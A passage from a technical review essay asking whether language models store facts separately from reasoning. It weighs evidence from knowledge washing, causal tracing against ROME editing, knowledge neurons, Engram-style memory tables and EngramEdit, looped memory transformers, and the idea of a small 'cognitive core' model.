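| Reasoning-specialised | −3% | −14% |
| Random, equal number | −2% | −2% |

This is a causal test with the right control, random damage of the same size, which did little harm to either ability. But with 30 questions per task, a 15-point loss is only four or five questions. If five answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, a sign test would give p = 0.06. The components also seem to have been chosen and tested on the same 60 prompts, which would exaggerate the dissociation.

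The abstract claims a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the methods section names only the Qwen model, and the conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work. The text also conflicts with the table of consistently specialised layers. In the text, layers 0–6 mainly handle recall and layers 17–27 mainly handle reasoning, but the table assigns reasoning to layers 1, 2 and 18, and recall to 15 others, including 17, 19 and 25.

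If Fartale and colleagues are right, attention and MLPs each contain some parts devoted to recall and others devoted to reasoning, which also conflicts with the idea that each ability belongs to one type of component. Of the consistently specialised attention heads, 239 were specialised for recall, 219 were specialised for reasoning and 125 were mixed. MLP neurons also specialised in both directions, with clusters around layer 4 for recall and layer 22 for reasoning.

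### Recording activity without interfering

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from LAW's inventors, compared 16 models on 24 benchmarks in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. Because most tasks need both retrieval and reasoning, they place tasks on a continuum by how much a model must transform information to reach an answer. They did not disable any part of the models, and they make no causal claim.

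Researchers measured how widely Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct spread its attention on all 24 benchmarks and what share of each hidden state was close to zero. In the lowest layers, that share varied between benchmarks but did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning tasks (p = 0.19). The share also depended heavily on how the prompt ended. When the researchers added "Answer:" to every prompt, the benchmarks' shares became more alike, and the new ranking of benchmarks correlated only weakly with the old one (0.37).

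This control also casts doubt on the layer findings of Fartale and colleagues, who recorded the same model at the last token of the prompt. Their linguistics puzzles look very different from one-line questions about capitals, so some of the "reasoning" components may have responded to the format rather than to the reasoning.

The clearest contrast came from probes used to predict the correct multiple-choice option from the hidden state before the model answered. In Qwen, the best probe beat always choosing the most common option by 69 percentage points on the science questions in SciQ, but by only 11 on the mathematics questions in MathQA. The margins on the other two tests were similar, at 22 points for biomedical questions and 18 for logic. A model that needs to write out several steps may not have worked out the answer yet, so a low score doesn't mean that reasoning happens elsewhere in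 the network.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Much of the evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts comes from causal tracing, which restores hidden states in a disrupted model, and from successful edits to those layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the two kinds of evidence agree by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and then editing each one with ROME at nine layers.

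The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. The tracing result for the fact at that layer explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing the usual layers still changed those facts.

ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. That can't explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues found similar results with three other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tested erasure, where the edit lowers the probability of the true answer. Across all their editing tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

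Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. LAW can therefore erase facts by editing layers that never stored them, so its success is weak evidence about where facts are stored. Their experiments used short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of knowledge or to larger models.

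Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where hidden states carry a fact, but not where an edit works best. They also suggest that understanding a model's mechanisms may not always help anyone change its behaviour. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept the criticism of tracing but dispute this suggestion. They argue that edits fall short because they change only MLPs, and that understanding whole circuits, including attention, would give better control.

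### Do knowledge neurons hold knowledge?

Niu and colleagues also challenge the idea that MLPs store knowledge at all. Dai and colleagues had traced individual facts to two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. One neuron responded to the singular words "this" and "that", and another to the plural "these" and "those". Grammar was about as localised as facts, and its neurons lay in the same upper layers.

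Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, so the link is causal. But such edits reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. The edit also made "scattered" less likely, which can precede a singular noun but more often precedes a plural one. The neuron seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Edits to knowledge neurons also change facts unreliably, with success rates between 1.7% and 47.9% in earlier tests.

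ROME changes the target statement almost every time, but the change doesn't spread to related statements as a change in knowledge should. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and that Rome is the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, not knowledge.

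Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME needs separate edits for a fact and its reverse. A defender of the memory view can reply that a model may store "Canada, capital, Ottawa" and "Ottawa, capital of, Canada" as two entries, and that a memory can work in only one direction. The finding about grammar is harder to answer. Following a supplied argument requires grammar, so MLP layers that hold grammar cannot be storing only facts.

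### Procedures, exceptions and shared machinery

Another approach traces which training texts influence a model's answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) did this for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 2.5 billion tokens of their training data. The models drew on mostly different documents for each factual question. For simple mathematical problems, the same document often had a similar influence on many questions of one type, and the most influential documents often showed a method in formulae or code.

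This suggests that reasoning relies on procedures shared across questions, while each fact relies on a few texts specific to it. It doesn't show where the network stores the procedures or the facts. The curvature edit removed rarely used weight directions and damaged arithmetic along with facts. That result is compatible with this one if many arithmetic problems share a procedure that ordinary text seldom needs.

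Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that shared procedures can also support memorisation in small transformers trained from scratch. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong answers. Another learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" from training data that also included some wrong answers. Both models eventually memorised the wrong answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly.

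The addition model still did the addition for the memorised cases. Early in training, it gave the correct sum even for problems it had only seen with a wrong answer. After it had memorised the wrong answers, the researchers could still read the right first digit from an intermediate layer about half the time, before the last layer replaced it. For the memorised error 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the activation of one neuron that normally responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000 dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while the rest of the neuron's pattern stayed largely the same.

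Du and colleagues then removed the intermediate person, such as Adam's mentor, from the relational model's hidden state. This harmed new answers most, but also substantially harmed memorised wrong answers, which do not logically require that person. In the addition model, they replaced the activity of MLP neurons with their activity from before memorisation. The model lost the memorised errors and still added correctly.

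Removing the memorised exceptions spared reasoning, but disrupting reasoning harmed recall of the exceptions, even though both used largely the same circuit. Knowledge washing could likewise remove facts and spare reasoning even if the model has no separate store of facts. The comparison is imperfect because these models memorised wrong answers to problems that a rule could solve, whereas a fact such as where James Gobbo lived can't be derived from a rule.

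### Which versions of separability survive

The claim that recall and reasoning run in separate components has the least support. MLPs hold word associations, grammar and arithmetic patterns as well as whatever facts they store. The architecture also doesn't fix which component does what. When a model had no MLP, attention took over the word associations, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that attention heads can select facts without an MLP. Training may still favour a rough division, with MLPs learning simple associations sooner and attention combining information from different places in the text.

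The claim that recall and reasoning run in different layers has only limited support. Middle layers matter for recalling many facts, but tracing finds facts across a wide range of layers, and edits to other layers can override them. The one study that assigns reasoning to later layers is inconsistent about which layers those are. Layers could still differ in how much they contribute to recall and reasoning, which would be enough to make some safer to edit than others.

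The direction version fits these results best, mainly because it is a weaker claim. It allows one matrix to serve both abilities, and it is compatible with memorised exceptions that make small adjustments to shared mechanisms. However, none of these studies compared the directions that facts and multi-step reasoning use in a pretrained model. The experiments on exceptions also suggest that removing memories without damaging reasoning may be easier than the reverse.

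Ordinary training may be one reason recall and reasoning are mixed, as proposed in the designed-in version. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes knowledge and reasoning as entangled because models acquire both at once, and tries to reduce the entanglement by training on abstract, rule-generated data before language, code or mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that such data creates modular structures that help with later algorithmic tasks. Changing the order of training encourages separation, but storing facts in a separate place requires a different architecture.

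## Models built with a separate memory for facts

GPT-J's design does not separate facts from reasoning, so researchers can only look for a separation after training. Some newer models have a separate store for facts from the start, and researchers can switch it off to see what the rest of the model can do alone. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such store, Engram, developed at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

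### How Engram looks up a phrase

An ordinary transformer needs several layers to work out what a name refers to. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". The hidden state at "Wales" represented the country in the first three layers, the title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only in layer 6. Engram replaces part of this work with a table lookup.

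The table holds vectors, which training adjusts like any other weights, not explicit entries such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). At each position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalization. A hash function, which is fixed arithmetic, converts each sequence into a row number. Different sequences can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, and two sequences that collide under one will rarely collide under all eight. Engram then joins the 16 retrieved rows into one vector, e.

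The same two or three words always retrieve the same rows, whatever the rest of the text is about. Engram therefore has a gate that controls how much of the retrieved content enters the network. One learned matrix, P, turns e into a vector to compare with the hidden state h, and another, Q, turns e into the content to add. The gate is

α = σ(n(h) · n(Pe) / √d)

where n rescales a vector to a standard length, d is the number of entries in h, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Engram adds αQe to the hidden state, after some mixing with nearby positions, and the block's attention and MLP layers then run as usual. The gate is sensitive. With d = 2,560, and leaving learned scale factors aside, a cosine similarity of 0.05 between the two vectors gives a gate of 0.93, and a similarity of −0.05 gives 0.07.

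Engram's gates open at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", but also at stock phrases such as "By the way". Engram is therefore a memory for phrases, many of them names, so switching it off removes more than facts.

### Switching the memory off

Cheng and colleagues trained a 26.7-billion-parameter model with 5.7 billion parameters in Engram tables at layers 2 and 15. They set the tables' output to zero and left everything else unchanged. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual benchmarks, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The curvature edit to OLMo-2, an ordinary model without a separate memory, also reduced factual scores more than reading comprehension, but the factual loss was much smaller.

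The model always had its memory during training, and Cheng and colleagues warn that testing it without the memory could add noise on tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore concentrated on the two extremes, facts and reading comprehension, and set the mixed tasks aside, so the test does not establish how much mathematics or multi-step reasoning survives.

The mismatch may also exaggerate the loss of facts. The TriviaQA score fell from 50.7% to about 15%, or 29% of the original, while a 4.1-billion-parameter model that never had a memory scored 33.0%. The rest of the network may have learned fewer facts because the tables supplied them, or it may store facts that it cannot retrieve without the input it was trained with. Guessing also inflates the share of the reading scores that is kept, since a model that guessed every answer on RACE-High, a four-choice test, would still keep about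 a third of the original score.

Larger models with similar memories divide the facts differently. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every table row to zero in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses Engram, and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a closely related memory.

| Test | DeepSeek: before | DeepSeek: after | Share kept | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
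| PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | 30% | 39.6% | 26.7% | 67% |
| Natural Questions | 32.7% | 23.4% | 71% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 83% | 75.4% | 65.7% | 87% |
| CMMLU | 89.5% | 81.4% | 91% | 88.8% | 84.3% | 95% |

PopQA contains questions about little-known people and works, and CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. The DeepSeek model lost most of its PopQA score but kept 83% of its TriviaQA score, while the smaller Engram model had kept 29% of its TriviaQA score. The tables seem to hold mainly rare facts, while the rest of the network stores most of the common ones. The DeepSeek model still gave well-formed answers but named the wrong things, much as the washed GPT models did. Chen and colleagues ran no reasoning tests on the models without their memories.

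### Why the memory raised reasoning scores

Cheng and colleagues also compared Engram with a model of the same size that had no memory. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. Engram's router chooses among 55 experts instead of 72, to make room for the memory tables. The two models used the same computation per token and the same training data. A third model had a larger table of 18.5 billion parameters.

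| Test | No memory | Engram, same size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| MATH | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| GSM8K | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |
| MMLU | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |

At equal size, the memory helped more on Big-Bench Hard than on any of the three knowledge tests in the table, and it barely affected PopQA. Some of the gains are small enough to be chance. For GSM8K, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points if we treat the two runs as independent, so the 2.2-point gain is weak evidence. The 5-point gain on Big-Bench Hard is much less likely to be chance.

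They argue that lookups save the early layers from assembling familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. When they converted the hidden state at each layer into a prediction, Engram's early layers were already closer to the final answer. When they compared hidden states between the two models, layer 5 with Engram most resembled roughly layer 12 without it. They made this comparison at the last token of named entities, where a phrase lookup should help most, so it shows that the model recognises names sooner, but not that it uses the saved layers for reasoning.

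A second proposed benefit is that attention has fewer local word patterns to handle and can draw on text further back. When Cheng and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal training loss, accuracy at finding several items in a long text still rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

If this account is right, recognising phrases and reasoning compete for layers in an ordinary transformer. This kind of entanglement concerns how the network learns to use its layers, and a fact might still be removed afterwards without harm. The benefits of a separate memory also have limits. In smaller experiments at a fixed total size, results were best when the table held about 20–25% of the parameters not in use for a given token, and larger shares did worse. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Bi and colleagues in which such a memory helped on some scientific reasoning problems and hurt on others.

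### Supplied facts and stored facts

The question "In which state is the city where the Space Needle stands?" can require two kinds of reasoning, depending on the prompt. If the prompt states that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that Seattle is in Washington, the model only has to connect two sentences. Without those sentences, it must recall the first fact, hold "Seattle" in its hidden state and use it to recall the second. Reading comprehension tests cover only the first kind of reasoning, so a model whose memory for facts has been removed may pass them and still fail the question when the prompt doesn't supply the facts.

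A model can also fail when it still has both facts. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026; not the Niu of the knowledge-neuron study) showed this in small transformers trained on an invented world of 2,000 entities and about 40,000 facts. The main model runs the same three layers four times. After each of the first three passes, it reads from a memory of 128 small MLPs, of which a router selects two. The first read retrieves the intermediate entity, such as Seattle, and the second uses it to find the answer.

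Niu deleted random parts of this memory and tested the model on single facts and on two-step questions whose combinations had not appeared in training.

| Share of memory deleted | Single facts recalled | Two-step questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 11.6% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

Missing facts cannot explain the loss. If a two-step question required only two successful recalls, accuracy after the 50% deletion should have been about 0.791² × 80.7%, or 50%, but it was 2%. A likely reason is that deletion distorts the retrieved vectors. A distorted vector can still favour the right answer to a direct question, but in a two-step question it also determines what the model looks up next, so the error affects the second lookup too.

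Recall could survive while a kind of reasoning fails simply because the reasoning task tolerates less error, so this result does not require a separate reasoning mechanism, even though it looks like the missing half of the double dissociation. The two tests also differ in familiarity, because the individual facts had all appeared word for word in training and the two-step combinations were new.

Answering two-step questions also depended on parts of the model outside the memory. Removing the router, which has about 0.15% as many parameters as the memory, eliminated both single-fact recall and two-step answers. Removing the MLPs outside the memory left 21% of single facts on average, with large differences between training runs, but almost no two-step answers. Reasoning over stored facts therefore needed the memory, the router and the surrounding network, so it can't be attributed to memory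 or computation alone. The washing benchmarks had no questions that required chaining two facts the model still knew, so LAW could have damaged this ability without affecting its scores.

### Editing the memory instead of the network

Engram's table has a weakness on two-step questions because Engram looks up entries using words in the text. The question about the Space Needle does not contain "Seattle", so the model cannot retrieve what the table stores under "Seattle" until it writes that word.

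This weakness shows up in Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, who change facts by altering only the table. They used LongCat-Flash-Lite, a 68.5-billion-parameter model with 31.4 billion parameters in a memory similar to Engram's. EngramEdit first finds how the memory's output must change for the model to give the new answer, using several phrasings of each fact. It then divides that change among the word sequences that the phrasings share. Let A record which phrasing uses which sequence, B hold the required changes, and U hold the updates, with uⱼ the update for sequence j. EngramEdit minimises

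‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The weight λⱼ is larger for short and common sequences, which penalizes changes to them more heavily. It serves the same purpose as KKᵀ in MEMIT. An MLP edit can slightly affect every input, but an EngramEdit update has no effect unless its exact word sequence occurs in the text.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model ranked the new answer above the old one for 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of paraphrases. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. MoEEdit, a method that edits the model's MLP experts, did as well on the edited prompts but reached only 67.1% on paraphrases and 63.5% on neighbouring facts. When Cai and colleagues switched off the updates for a fact, the model largely returned to the old answer, while switching off the same number of unrelated updates had no effect. This is good evidence that the model was reading the new facts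 from the table.

Cai and colleagues then tested chains of edited facts. For example, one edit makes the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom, another changes the UK's head of state, and the model has to name the head of state of Santos's country. The model got 9.5% of two-step questions right when it had to answer at once and 36.9% when it could write out its reasoning, compared with 12.6% for the best rival method. With written reasoning, it got 20.1% of three-step questions and 15.1% of four-step questions right. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing an intermediate fact puts its word sequences into the text, which lets the model retrieve the edited entries. Most chains failed even with written reasoning, although nearly all the single edits in the CounterFact test had worked.

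In Niu's models, the memory's address comes from the hidden state, so the model can look up an entity that the text doesn't name. When Niu edited the first fact in a chain, the two-step answer changed to match in 78–92% of cases, depending on the training run. In a plain transformer without a memory, the two-step answer changed in at most 3% of cases, even though the direct edit always worked. These models are very small, but the result suggests why ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL often failed to carry over to related statements. The later computation may never read from the weights that ROME changed.

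After 5,000 edits with EngramEdit, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six tests of general ability, but each test had only 100 examples, and none covered mathematics or long reasoning. EngramEdit replaces facts rather than deleting them. Deletion would be awkward because one memory entry is used for everything the model associates with a phrase, and the fact may also be stored in the rest of the network.

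Other designs keep facts outside the network's weights. RETRO, for example, retrieves passages from a database of trillions of tokens. A developer can delete a record from the database without changing the weights, although the model may still have learned the same fact in training. If the search finds the right passages, the model can answer from the supplied text instead of relying on facts stored in its weights. However, Niu cites a study by Geng and colleagues in which adding a retrieval memory to a finished model helped on tasks that depend on recall but hurt multi-step reasoning, even when the search was perfect.

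### The case for a small model without memorised facts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed a "cognitive core", a small model that can reason but memorises little and looks facts up when needed. Such a model would be cheaper to run, and its owners could correct its facts without retraining it.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Engram kept most of its reading comprehension without its tables, and a model with a search tool mostly has to read. Small models can also be strong at mathematics while knowing relatively few facts. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Logos, a 10.2-billion-parameter model that solved 67.5% of the AIME 2025 problems and ranked second of 30 models in mathematics, but trailed others in factual recall.

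Logos also trailed in programming and in following instructions, so a model that is good at mathematics is not necessarily good at everything else. Vollmer did not strip Logos of facts, since the model trained on about a trillion tokens of text. Its weak recall and strong mathematics may simply reflect its training data.

A more basic objection is that a model needs knowledge to know what to look up. Someone who has never heard of inner tubes will not search for how to patch one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a huge table for facts, but it still answered 68% of TriviaQA questions after Chen and colleagues emptied the table, so training had also stored many facts in the rest of the network. It is also unclear which knowledge is dispensable. A core that could not add would be of little use, and in OLMo-2, removing rarely used weight directions harmed arithmetic even more than most factual recall.

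Looking things up also takes time, and one failed search can spoil a long chain of reasoning. Engram's gains on reasoning tests came from adding a memory, which is some reason to doubt that removing knowledge improves reasoning. A fair test would train two models of equal size, one on ordinary text and one on text with most specific facts removed or replaced, give both the same search tool, and compare them on long problems.

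### From built-in stores to ordinary transformers

Engram and EngramEdit show that a network can still read and classify text when researchers switch off or rewrite the part that stores many of its facts. This supports the separability hypothesis for models designed to store facts separately, at least for rare facts and for reasoning over supplied text.

Models with a separate memory are poor evidence about GPT-J, because having the memory changes what the rest of the network learns. In Niu's experiments, a looped transformer without a memory recalled 99.8% of the invented facts from its own weights. When Niu trained the same kind of network with a memory and then switched the memory off, it recalled only 33%. The second network could also have learned the facts in its weights, but it mostly relied on the memory instead.

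Building a separate memory also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Vollmer gave Logos a phrase memory with 1.77 billion parameters, but its gates closed during training. Deleting the entire memory changed the model's loss on new text by less than 0.001. Vollmer also found that a programming error had applied the wrong optimiser to part of the network throughout pretraining, and warns that all conclusions about the architecture depend on that, since the gates might have stayed open with a different optimiser.
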